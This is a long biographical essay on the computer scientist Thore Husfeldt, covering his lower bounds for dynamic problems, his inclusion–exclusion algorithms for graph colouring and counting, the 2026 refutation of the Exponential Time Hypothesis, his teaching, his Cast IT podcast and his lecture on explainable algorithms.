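# Thore Husfeldt: the career of an algorithms researcher and his writing on AI risk

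## Doctorate, university posts and early work on lower bounds

Thore Husfeldt is a theoretical computer scientist and a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen who was previously affiliated with Lund University in Sweden for many years. Much of his research concerns algorithms for problems that have no known fast solution. People who follow the debate on AI risk are more likely to know him for *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"; Husfeldt, 2015), a review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a machine with superhuman abilities could destroy humanity. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), who thinks Bostrom's arguments are strong enough to deserve serious attention, presented the review to blog readers as the latest contribution from a varied camp that considers the risk an illusion. Husfeldt's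 objections to Bostrom come from the theory of computation, the field in which he began his career.

### Running time, lower bounds and P versus NP

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, precise enough for a machine to carry out. Its running time is the number of basic steps it takes on an input of size n. Theorists care mostly about how fast this number grows with n. A polynomial running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An exponential running time, such as 2^n, multiplies by a fixed factor each time n grows by one.

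On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm with running time n³ handles an input of size 50 in about a tenth of a millisecond, while one with running time 2^n needs 13 days. At size 100, the polynomial algorithm takes a millisecond and the exponential one about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware barely helps the exponential algorithm. Because 2^10 is 1,024, a computer a thousand times as fast can only handle inputs that are larger by ten in the same time. Exhaustive search, which tries every candidate in turn, usually takes exponential time, since n yes-or-no choices make 2^n candidates.

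A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can solve a problem in less than a stated time. Researchers need one to show that a problem is hard, whereas a fast algorithm is enough to show that it is easy. A lower bound has to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, so good ones are scarce, and many depend on an unproved assumption.

The best-known assumption of this sort is that P does not equal NP, where P and NP are two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. For a large sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is quick, but completing it may not be. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most researchers expect the answer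 to be no. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP. A proof of NP-hardness is therefore a conditional lower bound, because it shows that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

### Dynamic computation at Aarhus

In his doctoral work, Husfeldt proved lower bounds that need no such assumption. He wrote his thesis at BRICS, a computer science centre of the Danish National Research Foundation at Aarhus University. The university and the Mathematics Genealogy Project both list Sven Skyum as his supervisor. The university dates the doctorate to 2 May 1997, and BRICS issued the 90-page thesis, *Dynamic Computation*, that December.

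A dynamic algorithm works on data that keep changing. It receives a stream of updates and queries, and should answer each query without starting from scratch. Husfeldt and Rauhe (1997), in *Hardness Results for Dynamic Problems by Extensions of Fredman and Saks' Chronogram Method*, observed that two trivial solutions always exist. The algorithm can reorganise its data after every update to prepare for every future query, or it can do nothing until a query arrives and then read the whole history of updates. For many problems, no algorithm can make both updates and queries fast.

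The standard example is the prefix-sum problem. Suppose a list has a million entries, each 0 or 1. An update changes one entry, and a query asks for the sum of the first i entries. Here are four ways to store the list, with the worst-case number of memory cells that each operation has to touch:

| Method | Update | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Plain array | 1 | up to 1,000,000 |
| All million sums stored in advance | up to 1,000,000 | 1 |
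| 1,000 blocks of 1,000 entries | about 2,000 | 2 |
| Binary tree | about 20 | about 20 |

The block method keeps running totals within each block and across blocks, so a query adds two numbers. In the tree, the entries are the leaves, and every node above them stores the sum of the leaves below it. The tree has 20 levels because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. An update corrects the sums on one path from leaf to root, and a query adds at most one stored sum per level.

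Michael Fredman and Michael Saks had already proved that no design can perform both operations in a fixed number of steps however long the list grows. At least one of the two operations must take time of order log n / log log n. Here log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, about 20 for a million, and log log n is the logarithm of that, a little over 4. The quotient for a million is between 4 and 5, but "of order" leaves out a constant factor, so the theorem describes how the time must grow with n and does not imply that a list of a million entries requires at least five steps.

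The bound for lists with such small entries cannot be improved, because a data structure by Paul Dietz achieves it. His structure improves on the binary tree by giving each node more children. If each node had 20 children instead of two, a tree over a million entries would have five levels.

These results hold in the cell probe model, where memory consists of cells of about log n bits each, 20 bits in the example. An algorithm's running time is the number of cell reads and writes it makes, and all other computation is ignored. Real computers also need time for that other computation, so a lower bound in this model holds even for algorithms that use hashing, pointer tricks or unusual processor instructions.

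Husfeldt and Theis Rauhe extended this work by investigating why the problem is hard. They gave the query algorithm some of the information it would otherwise have to find, and examined whether the problem was still hard. They used a slightly more general list, with entries −1, 0 and +1, and a query that returns only whether the sum of the first i entries is odd or even.

One form of help was nondeterminism, which lets the query algorithm guess. It answers yes if any possible guess leads to a yes. Suppose the data are points in the plane and the query is whether a given rectangle contains any of them. The only difficulty is finding such a point, so an algorithm that can guess one just has to check that it is stored and lies in the rectangle. But guessing doesn't help with prefix sums or with deciding whether the number of points in the rectangle is odd, and the lower bound of order log n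 / log log n still holds for both.

The other form of help, which seems even greater, is a number guaranteed to be within one of the true sum. If that number is 500,000, the query algorithm only has to determine whether the sum is even, like 500,000, or odd, like 499,999 and 500,001. Husfeldt and Rauhe proved that this step is as hard as the whole problem.

Their theorem about guessing also states the trade-off between the operations. If updates take time t_u and cells have b bits, then the query time is at least of order

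log n / log(b · t_u · log n).

When updates are fast, this bound is log n / log log n. When an update may take about √n steps, the denominator grows in proportion to log n and the bound becomes constant, which is consistent with the block method in the table.

The proof extends Fredman and Saks's chronogram method. Husfeldt and Rauhe consider a long random series of updates followed by a single query. They divide the updates into epochs, counting backwards from the query, so that each epoch is many times as long as all the later ones combined. Each memory cell is stamped with the epoch in which it was last written. Cells last written before a given epoch hold no information about it, and the updates after it are too few for the cells they write to hold much. The information about that epoch needed to answer the query must therefore be in the cells stamped with that epoch.

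The updates are also far enough apart that different choices within one epoch usually change the right answer at a large share of positions. So for every epoch, and for at least half of the possible update series, at least one query in sixteen must read a cell from that epoch. Summing over the epochs shows that the query time is at least 1/32 of the number of epochs, which is of order log n / log log n when updates are fast. To handle guessing, Husfeldt and Rauhe count a stamp only if it appears on every series of guesses that ends in a yes.

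This strength also limits the method, as they pointed out themselves. Because the chronogram method gives the same bound with and without guessing, it can never prove more than the best guessing algorithm allows. The rectangle question is easy with guessing, so the method cannot show that it is hard without guessing.

The prefix-sum bound also extends to other problems, including ones that don't involve lists of numbers. If a fast algorithm for another problem could be turned into a fast algorithm for prefix sums, then that problem cannot have a fast algorithm either. Theorists call such a translation a reduction. The extra help makes reductions simpler to construct, because they can use guesses or an almost correct sum.

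Husfeldt's doctoral work included algorithms as well as lower bounds. The earliest case was reachability in graphs, where the problem is to maintain a network of one-way links under insertions and deletions and answer questions of the form "is there a directed path from u to v?". *Fully Dynamic Transitive Closure in Plane Dags with one Source and one Sink* (Husfeldt, 1994) gave an algorithm that handles updates and queries in logarithmic time for networks that lie in the plane without crossings, contain no cycles and have a single source and a single sink. The same report proved a lower bound of order log n / log log n, and Husfeldt described this as the first dynamic problem on directed graphs with almost matching upper and lower bounds.

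Checking whether brackets balance is another problem linked to sums. If every opening bracket counts as +1 and every closing one as −1, the string is balanced exactly when the running total never drops below zero and ends at zero. With Rauhe and Stephen Alstrup, Husfeldt later showed that the optimal time for checking balance while single brackets flip direction is of order log n / log log n.

For some questions, the full bound took two attempts. One example is whether as many men as women on a constantly changing guest list arrived before noon. Husfeldt, Rauhe and Skyum (1996) proved a bound for this equality question in *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Transitive Closure, Planar Point Location, and Parentheses Matching*, but it was only of the order of the square root of log n / log log n. The stronger theorems removed the square root a year later.

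Pǎtraşcu and Demaine (2005) later introduced a different technique and proved a stronger lower bound for prefix sums, of order log n, which matches the running time of the binary tree. Their bound does not contradict Dietz's faster structure, because it applies to lists whose entries are large numbers that fill a memory cell. For lists of bits, the older bound is still the right one.

### From Lund to Copenhagen

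By 2003 Husfeldt was at Lund University, his listed affiliation on the journal version of his work with Rauhe, *New lower bound techniques for dynamic partial sums and related problems* (2003). Some of his lower bounds from the Lund years, unlike the cell probe bounds, depend on unproven assumptions. In 2004 he announced a paper with Andreas Björklund and Sanjeev Khanna on finding long paths in directed graphs. They proved that even if a graph has a path through all n of its points, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a path of length n^ε, for any fixed ε above zero, unless P equals NP. They also proved a sharper result under a stronger conjecture, that no algorithm solves the logic problem Satisfiability in subexponential time. Björklund went on to work with Husfeldt on exact exponential-time algorithms, the research for which Husfeldt is better known.

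In April 2007 Husfeldt became docent, a Swedish academic rank often translated as associate professor, and announced on his news page that he had "levelled up". The rank required a public lecture, and he gave his on the classification of computational problems, with a title in honour of Linnaeus. That November he wrote that Lund was about to lose its computer science education, though programmes in computer engineering and information systems would continue. He was frustrated but had not been fired, despite the impression a local newspaper had given. In June 2008 he reported accepting a permanent position at the IT University of Copenhagen while keeping the one in Lund.

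Husfeldt held the two posts at the same time for more than a decade. The IT University of Copenhagen made him a professor on 1 October 2019 and at the time described him as a professor at Lund too. Lund's publication database now lists him as *Thore Husfeldt (Former)*. He has also been deputy head of department for education in Copenhagen, the title the university network EUNIS used when introducing him as a conference speaker.

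Husfeldt became connected to a third university, the University of Copenhagen, through the research centre Basic Algorithms Research Copenhagen (BARC). In *Copenhagen launches international powerhouse for algorithm research* (2017), the IT University presented him as one of four researchers behind BARC. A grant of nearly 40 million Danish kroner to Mikkel Thorup of the University of Copenhagen paid for the centre. Thorup and Alstrup, another of the four, had both already written papers with Husfeldt. The centre opened at the University of Copenhagen in September 2017, and the university lists Husfeldt as a visiting professor in its computer science department. At the IT University he leads a successor project, BARC2, which runs from 2024 to 2029.

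Husfeldt's main service to the field outside these universities has been to ICALP, the International Colloquium on Automata, Languages and Programming, Europe's leading conference in theoretical computer science. He hosted it in Copenhagen in 2014. In November 2017 he joined the council of the conference's parent body, the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science, to raise ICALP's scientific quality, according to BARC's *Thore Husfeldt joins the esteemed EATCS council* (2017). By then he had been a keynote speaker at ICALP and won its best paper award. The association's page *ICALP Steering Committee* lists him as chair of the committee from July 2025 to July 2026.

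During that year iCORE, an organisation that ranks computer science conferences, raised ICALP from A to A*, its top grade. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so these grades can affect careers. In *ITU professor involved in upgrading of European Theoretical Computer Science* (2026), Husfeldt told the IT University that some institutions had advised young researchers against submitting to ICALP because it was "only A". He credited the new grade with a 20 percent rise in submissions for 2026, although one year's figure is weak evidence that the grade caused the rise. His colleague Eva Rotenberg said that the A* conferences open to her had until then been three American ones. ICALP also has a broader scope than those three. Riko Jacob, who heads the theory section at the IT University, pointed out that it includes logic and formal methods for programming languages,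 while theory in the United States mostly means algorithms and computational complexity.

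## Research on exponential-time algorithms and counting problems

In the mid-2000s Husfeldt and Björklund began to look for the fastest possible algorithms for problems that they had little hope of solving in polynomial time. These exact algorithms find the true optimum rather than an approximation. They take exponential time, c^n, and the aim is to make the base c as small as possible. This work is the background to the appeal to computational hardness in Husfeldt's 2015 review of Bostrom.

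Even a modest reduction in the base of an exponential running time lets a computer handle larger inputs. In 2^50 steps, an algorithm with base 3 can handle inputs of size 31, one with base 2.4023 can handle 39, and one with base 2 can handle 50. For some problems, as Cygan, Dell and colleagues observed in *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT* (2014), researchers have found a series of ever smaller improvements. For others, such as graph colouring, they have a good algorithm, which Husfeldt helped to find, but seem unable to lower its base any further.

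### Colouring a graph in 2^n time

Colouring a graph means giving each of its n points a colour so that linked points have different colours. The problem is to use as few colours as possible. In an exam timetable, for instance, the points are exams, two exams are linked if a student takes both, and the colours are time slots.

Exhaustive search for a colouring of n points with k colours tries k^n assignments. A better method uses the fact that points of the same colour form an independent set, meaning no two of them are linked. One can colour a graph with k colours exactly when one can remove an independent set and colour the rest with k − 1. An algorithm can apply this rule to every subset of the points, smallest first, and store the answers. That takes about 3^n steps, because each point is either outside the current subset, in the independent set removed from it, or among the points that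 remain.

In 1976 Eugene Lawler noticed that it is enough to remove only maximal independent sets, those to which no other point can be added. A graph with s points has at most 3^(s/3) of them, and summing over all subsets gives (1 + 3^(1/3))^n, or about 2.4423^n. David Eppstein later lowered the base to 2.4151, and Jesper Makholm Byskov lowered it to 2.4023. Björklund and Husfeldt reached 2.3236 in 2006 using inclusion–exclusion. Later that year they lowered the base to 2, and Mikko Koivisto in Helsinki independently did the same. The three merged their papers for the *SIAM Journal on Computing*.

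Inclusion–exclusion is a way of counting the objects that meet every condition by alternately adding and subtracting simpler counts. Here the objects are lists of k non-empty independent sets, and the conditions are that each point lies in at least one set on the list. Let V be the set of all points, and let i(X) be the number of non-empty independent sets inside a subset X. Then the number of lists that cover V is

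the sum, over all subsets X of V, of (−1)^(|V| − |X|) · i(X)^k.

The graph has a colouring with k colours exactly when this number is above zero.

The term i(X)^k counts every list whose sets all lie inside X. A list that covers V lies inside no X except V itself, so the sum counts it once. If a list misses some point v, the subsets X that contain the list come in pairs, one with v and one without. The two subsets in each pair differ in size by one, so their terms have opposite signs and the list cancels out.

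In a triangle, where all three points are linked, only single points are independent sets. So i(X) is the number of points in X: 3 for the whole triangle, 2 for each of the three pairs, 1 for each of the three single points, and 0 for the empty set. For two colours the sum is 9 − 12 + 3 = 0, so two colours are too few. For three colours it is 27 − 24 + 3 = 6, which is the number of ways to assign three colours to the three points.

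The sets on a list may overlap, so the sum can exceed the number of colourings. Husfeldt (2011), in *Invitation to Algorithmic Uses of Inclusion–Exclusion*, worked through a triangle with a fourth point linked to one corner. With three colours, the graph has 12 colourings but the sum is 18, because in six of the lists the fourth point lies in two sets. This does no harm, since the point can keep either colour. The counting is easy because the sets need not be disjoint.

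The algorithm still has to find i(X) for all 2^n subsets. For each X, it picks a point v in X. An independent set inside X either leaves v out, or contains v and therefore none of its neighbours. Both cases lead to a smaller subset, whose count is already in the table if the algorithm starts with the smallest subsets. Each entry takes a few steps, so the total is about 2^n, but the table needs memory for 2^n numbers. Counting afresh for each X needs hardly any memory but takes about 3^n steps. Ignoring smaller factors, a computer doing a billion steps a second would handle 30 points in one second with the table and in more than two days without it.

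Husfeldt credited Richard Karp with showing that inclusion–exclusion works for a wide range of sequencing and packing problems, and remarked that Karp's paper had been in "relative obscurity until recently". One of these problems is to find a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point of a graph exactly once. Such routes are hard to count, but walks that may revisit points are easy to count because an algorithm can extend them one step at a time and only has to track where they end. For a graph with n points, the algorithm counts all walks with n stops, then subtracts and adds back those that avoid certain points, until only walks that visit all n points are left. These walks have only n stops, so they cannot repeat a point. Husfeldt likened the method to a sieve.

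### Subset convolution and the Tutte polynomial

Koivisto and Petteri Kaski then joined Björklund and Husfeldt, and the four turned the idea into a general method. Suppose that f and g each assign a number to every subset of n items. Their subset convolution assigns to each set S the sum of f(T) · g(S \ T) over all ways of splitting S into a part T and the remainder S \ T. Many algorithms that combine two smaller solutions into a larger one compute this sum. Computing it directly for every S takes 3^n steps. In 2007 the four showed how to do it in about n² · 2^n steps.

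Their method again starts by allowing the two parts to overlap, as long as their union is S, which inclusion–exclusion handles quickly. The algorithm also tracks the sizes of the parts. Two sets whose union is S are disjoint exactly when their sizes add up to the size of S, so the sizes are enough to identify the true splits.

One application of fast subset convolution is the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the smallest tree connecting t given points in a network. The classical algorithm by Dreyfus and Wagner takes 3^t steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Fast subset convolution lowered this to 2^t. Cygan and colleagues noted that this improvement had taken more than 30 years.

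In 2008 the same four authors gave an algorithm for the Tutte polynomial, which has two variables, x and y, and encodes a large amount of information about a graph. At x = 1, y = 1 it gives the number of spanning trees, which are the ways to connect all the points without making a cycle. At x = −2, y = 0 it gives the number of colourings with three colours, up to a simple factor. Other values correspond to the Ising and Potts models, which physicists use to describe magnets. The polynomial is defined as a sum over all subsets of the links. A graph with 20 points can have 190 links, which gives 2^190 terms. The new algorithm takes about 2^n time for a graph with n points, so the main factor for 20 points is 2^20, about a million.

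### Hardness of counting

Husfeldt then asked, with Holger Dell, Dániel Marx, Nina Taslaman and Martin Wahlén, whether these algorithms could be much improved. Besides the Tutte polynomial, they studied the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of all n! products. If the entries are 0s and 1s that record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

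The determinant has the same definition except that some products get a minus sign, but it takes only polynomial time to compute. For the permanent, the best general method is a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963, which also uses inclusion–exclusion and needs about n · 2^n operations. For n = 20, that is about 21 million operations, compared with more than 10^18 products in the definition.

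*Exponential Time Complexity of the Permanent and the Tutte Polynomial* (Dell, Marx and colleagues, 2012) explains why the usual assumptions were too coarse for its purpose. P could differ from NP even if NP-hard problems had algorithms far faster than 2^n. #P-hardness, the standard notion of hardness for counting problems, has the same weakness. Computing the Tutte polynomial is #P-hard even for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, yet there is an algorithm for planar graphs whose running time has an exponent that grows only like √n.

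Husfeldt and his coauthors started from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem about n variables that can each be true or false. The input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. ETH is the hypothesis that no algorithm can do this in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than every fixed multiple of n.

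Husfeldt and his co-authors introduced #ETH, a counting version of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that no deterministic algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula with n variables in time 2^o(n). An algorithm that counts them also decides whether there are any, so ETH implies #ETH. Nobody knew whether the converse held. Counting seemed harder than deciding, so #ETH was the safer assumption.

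If #ETH holds, then for most choices of x and y no algorithm evaluates the Tutte polynomial in time 2^o(n) on graphs that may have several links between the same two points. For simple graphs, the bound is slightly weaker at many of these choices. The line y = 1 remained what the five called "uncharted territory". For the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, #ETH gave a bound that was off by a logarithmic factor in the exponent. They removed that factor by assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n) either. The resulting bound rules out time 2^o(m), where m is the number of 1s in the matrix. Under the same assumption, they proved that counting independent sets takes exponential time.

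These results excluded running times whose exponent grows more slowly than n, but left room for, say, 1.9^n. Proving even that required keeping the constructed graphs small. A common trick for the Tutte polynomial replaces each link with a path of two links, which turns an algorithm for one choice of x and y into an algorithm for another. But it adds a point for every link, and a dense graph with n points has on the order of n² links. The new graph therefore has on the order of n² points, and a lower bound that is exponential in n is exponential only in the square root of the new graph's size. To avoid this growth, the five modified the known constructions or replaced them.

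### Algebraic algorithms since 2022

In 2022, Björklund, Husfeldt and Kaski used the permanent in a very different way, to show how to find the shortest even cycle in a directed graph in polynomial time. An even cycle passes through an even number of points. No polynomial-time algorithm for this problem was known before. Just deciding whether a directed graph has any even cycle had been an open problem for more than two decades, until researchers solved it in the late 1990s.

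Their algorithm compares the permanent with the determinant. It gives every point a link to itself, puts random weights on the links, and writes the graph as a matrix. Each product in the permanent corresponds to a set of cycles that together pass through every point once, where a point may form a cycle on its own. The determinant contains the same products, but those with an odd number of even cycles have a minus sign. Subtracting the determinant from the permanent leaves twice the sum of those products. Each of them contains at least one even cycle, so the difference is zero if the graph has no even cycles.

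Permanents, however, are hard to compute in general. They are easy to compute modulo 2, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, but then the difference is always zero. Modulo 4, the factor of two does not become zero, and Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that the permanent is still easy to compute. But four numbers are too few for random weights to work, so the main technical step was to construct larger number systems with the same useful properties as arithmetic modulo 4.

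In 2025 Husfeldt returned to colouring. With Björklund, Kaski, Radu Curticapean and Kevin Pratt, he proved that a deterministic algorithm can find the smallest number of colours in less than 1.9999^n time if the asymptotic rank conjecture holds. Volker Strassen's conjecture is about how many multiplications certain computations need on a large scale. It would imply that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in little more than n² steps.

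That premise is now false. Bill Gasarch reported in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI had proved that arithmetic circuits need at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions for matrix multiplication. Maier dates the preprint to 24 November in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The 2025 theorem is still correct as an if-then statement, but it no longer gives a reason to expect a colouring algorithm faster than 2^n. Such an algorithm might still exist, because the theorem's proof uses the conjecture only for particular computations, and a weaker assumption about those could be enough.

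### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, ETH itself had been refuted. In August 2026 the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent is of order n · log log n / √(log n). Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions.

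*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) also refutes ETH. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm also counts solutions, so #ETH is false too, and the extra caution of assuming only #ETH gave no protection. The assumption about randomised algorithms is false as well, since the algorithm is deterministic and a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one. Both companies have versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

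OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

Husfeldt's algorithms and the cell probe bounds from his doctoral years did not rely on ETH, so they remain valid. When the number of colours is fixed, however, there is now a faster alternative to the 2^n colouring algorithm. Colouring with three colours can be expressed as a 3-SAT formula with 3n variables, one for each pair of a vertex and a colour, so the new algorithms solve it in time 2^o(n). When the number of colours may grow with the graph, the clauses in this translation grow too, and the new theorems do not apply. Computational Complexity pointed out that OpenAI's algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman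 problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables.

A conditional lower bound may still be true when its assumption is false, as Fortnow stressed, but some of the 2012 bounds are now known to be false. The clearest case is the bound for counting independent sets. This problem amounts to counting the solutions of a formula with one variable per point and two variables per clause, which the new algorithms do in time 2^o(n). The number of colourings with three colours can also be computed in time 2^o(n), so the bound for the Tutte polynomial at x = −2, y = 0 is false too.

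The 2^o(m) bound for the permanent fails as well. The permanent equals the number of solutions to a logical formula with about 3m variables. The formula has one variable for each 1 in the matrix, which records whether a choice includes that entry, and about two helper variables per entry, which enforce exactly one choice in every row and column. For large enough matrices with few 1s in each row, counting these solutions is faster than using Ryser's formula. In a dense matrix, m is close to n², so the translation doesn't help. It is therefore an open question again whether some algorithm computes every permanent in time 2^o(n), and the same is true of the Tutte polynomial at most other choices of x and y.

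In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, as Computational Complexity reported, which fills part of the gap for the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this means no small circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. "Small" here means of polynomial size, so the theorem is weaker than an exponential bound, and it does not cover algorithms that manipulate the digits of the numbers in other ways. Unlike the 2012 bounds, it needs no unproved assumption.

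The main result of the 2004 paper on long directed paths, written with Björklund and Khanna, assumes only that P differs from NP, so the refutation of ETH does not affect it. The paper's sharper result assumes that Satisfiability has no subexponential algorithm. For 3-SAT, the usual starting point of such proofs, that assumption is ETH, so the sharper result has lost its support.

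## Teaching, exams and explaining algorithms to the public

Husfeldt won two teaching prizes at Lund University in 2007. LUNA, the natural science students' union, gave him its prize in May. It also nominated him for the prize awarded by the student unions of the whole university, which he received in October. The computer science students had already given him their own prize, the Golden Keyboard Award.

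In the nomination, which Husfeldt posted in full, LUNA wrote that computer science rests on so much theory that bad teaching makes it incomprehensible. The union praised his ability to make difficult theoretical arguments understandable, and thought this came largely from showing students what the theory is for. In his courses he made clear that natural scientists, social scientists and economists all rely on models from computer science when they analyse large amounts of data. He also told students when part of a course was hard or boring, because he thought this motivated them better than trivialising it.

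In March 2006 he talked about sudoku to upper-secondary pupils at the faculty's study days, because he could use it to introduce a good deal of science. The reading list he posted afterwards went as far as the complexity classes P and NP. In December, two months after the conference that accepted the 2^n colouring algorithm, he posted lecture notes on inclusion–exclusion for advanced undergraduates, with minimal prerequisites.

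A sudoku is a graph colouring problem. The 81 cells are the points, the nine digits are the colours, and a link joins any two cells that share a row, a column or a 3 × 3 box, so each cell has 20 neighbours. Some cells are already coloured, and the task is to colour the rest so that no two linked cells have the same colour.

### Good exams

Husfeldt was grateful for the nomination but did not think everything in it described good teaching. LUNA had also praised his enthusiasm and availability. He replied that these qualities are necessary, but that a terrible teacher can have them too.

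He cared more about what he called his "stubborn insistence on Good Exams". LUNA had credited him with helping to develop quality assurance models that recognise the central role of exams in learning. Students who want to pass study what they expect the exam to test, so a vague exam gives them little idea of what to learn. Husfeldt called it a myth that students like vague exams, as some teachers assume, and he took LUNA's recognition as confirmation.

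The prize shows that some engaged students valued Husfeldt's approach to exams. But one nomination is weak evidence of what most students prefer, because students who write nominations are not a random sample of those who sit exams. Husfeldt wrote that he had tried to engage "politically able and rational students" in honest debate, which lost him easy points but made him popular with some influential people.

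Husfeldt had never taken a course in pedagogy, and most of those he had looked at "disgusted" him. He wrote that he had stolen anything he did right from the best teachers he had met, who enjoy explaining difficult things very well. According to LUNA, he ran courses for laboratory assistants and changed the content of his own courses from term to term. He also argued that active researchers should teach, because computer science moves so fast that a teacher who spends time away from research struggles to keep up.

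### Cast IT

In March 2017 Husfeldt began hosting *Cast IT*, which the IT University of Copenhagen describes as a popular science podcast about the foundations of information technology. He interviews one researcher per episode, usually for about an hour. The first guest was Troels Bjerre Lund, who talked about poker-playing bots. The university's *CAST IT (audio)* catalogue lists 17 episodes up to October 2023, 14 of them from the first two years. The next episode appeared in June 2026 on the university's *Cast IT (video)*. In it, Husfeldt and his colleague Nutan Limaye talk to Avi Wigderson, winner of the Abel Prize and the Turing Award, about mathematics, computing and the future of academic research.

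Many guests come from other fields. Espen Aarseth spoke about founding the academic study of computer games, and Rebecca Slayton about software engineering and missile defence in the Cold War. Toby Walsh, Olle Häggström and Robin Hanson discussed the future of AI.

Limaye had been a guest herself in February 2022, soon after she and two co-authors won a best paper award for a lower bound on circuits that add and multiply. She and Husfeldt discussed how to prove a lower bound at all, a question that also underlies his doctoral work.

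Other episodes are about algorithms that affect the public. In 2018 Claire Mathieu explained the new French system for college admissions, which handles close to a million applicants and more than ten thousand programmes. The system builds on a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In the basic version, every applicant first applies to their favourite programme. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others. The rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone the programme had kept earlier. The process stops when every applicant either has a place or has run out of choices.

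The outcome is stable, which means that no applicant and programme would both rather have each other than what they got. Suppose Anna prefers physics to the programme that admitted her. She must have applied to physics earlier, and it rejected her because it had filled its places with applicants it ranked higher. A programme only replaces an applicant with one it ranks higher, so everyone physics finally admits also ranks above Anna.

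Mathieu also said that the real task is much harder than the textbook one because it involves legal, administrative and political requirements, which are often vague or conflicting. Husfeldt explained matching algorithms on the Danish news programme *Deadline* in September 2022, in a short item about the dating app Tinder, according to BARC's *Thore Husfeldt explains the algorithms behind Tinder* (2022).

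Two further interviews dealt with trust. In one, from 2017, Carsten Schürmann, who studies technology and democracy, discussed electronic elections. An election has to produce a result that both winners and losers accept, and Husfeldt asked where trust in the result comes from when voters can no longer see how the count works.

In December 2020 Mikkel Thorup explained Denmark's contact tracing app for Covid-19. In such a system, phones exchange random codes with other phones nearby, and each phone checks whether it has received a code from someone who later tested positive, so no authority needs a list of who met whom. But Husfeldt noted that phones already track their owners and that this information could save lives, and he asked whether privacy in a pandemic was "a form of manslaughter".

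The October 2023 episode was about teaching. Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education in Amsterdam, has written a book on why people find programming hard to learn and designed *Hedy*, a programming language for beginners. Learners type text, as professional programmers do, but the rules change as they progress. The language is very forgiving at first but can do little, and by the end it has become a substantial part of the widely used language Python. Children learning to program give the designers constant feedback. In its notes on the episode, the IT University of Copenhagen is enthusiastic about teaching some programming to everyone rather than all of programming to a few.

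Husfeldt also appeared on the Social Media and Politics Podcast before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect. He discussed how the algorithms of Facebook and Google had developed and what they meant for democracy.

### "Algorithms, explained"

Husfeldt turned this interest into an argument in his inaugural lecture as a professor in Copenhagen, "Algorithms, explained", in November 2019. In *Inaugural Lecture by Professor Thore Husfeldt*, he defined algorithms as "universal descriptions of how to do things". He placed them at the end of some 25,000 years of development, in which people had earlier found universal ways to describe quantities, words and music. The lecture's other theme was the changing values of computer science, which spans the last 50 of those years.

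Husfeldt told the IT University of Copenhagen that he hoped to use his professorship to bring certain values to a wide audience, rather than to probe very deep into one field, as professors often do. One of these values is explainability. Research on efficient algorithms has traditionally aimed at computations that take less time or energy. Husfeldt said that some researchers now also want algorithms to be easier to understand, and that he supports them.

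The argument for explainability is political. Citizens must be able to ask for an explanation of every law that affects their lives, and the same applies to algorithms that affect them, now that algorithms are part of policymaking. As more decisions depend on technology, the explanation has to be available in the mathematics. If nobody can follow how a program reached a decision, an official who has to justify it can only guess.

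Husfeldt's example was the age of majority. The law treats a person as an adult if at least 18 years have passed since their birth. This is a simple algorithm that takes two dates and returns yes or no. He granted that a test might be more accurate if it accounted for maturity, intelligence and the influence of alcohol, "but because of democratic reasons we do not want that".

He didn't give those reasons, but some are easy to supply. Anyone can work out in advance whether the age rule will let them vote, and can check the decision afterwards. Officials have no room to favour one person over another. Voters who dislike the rule can argue for a different age. A test of maturity would require somebody to define maturity and somebody to judge it, and such discretion is open to abuse. Some southern US states required voters to pass literacy tests until the 1960s, and officials used them to keep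 Black citizens from voting.

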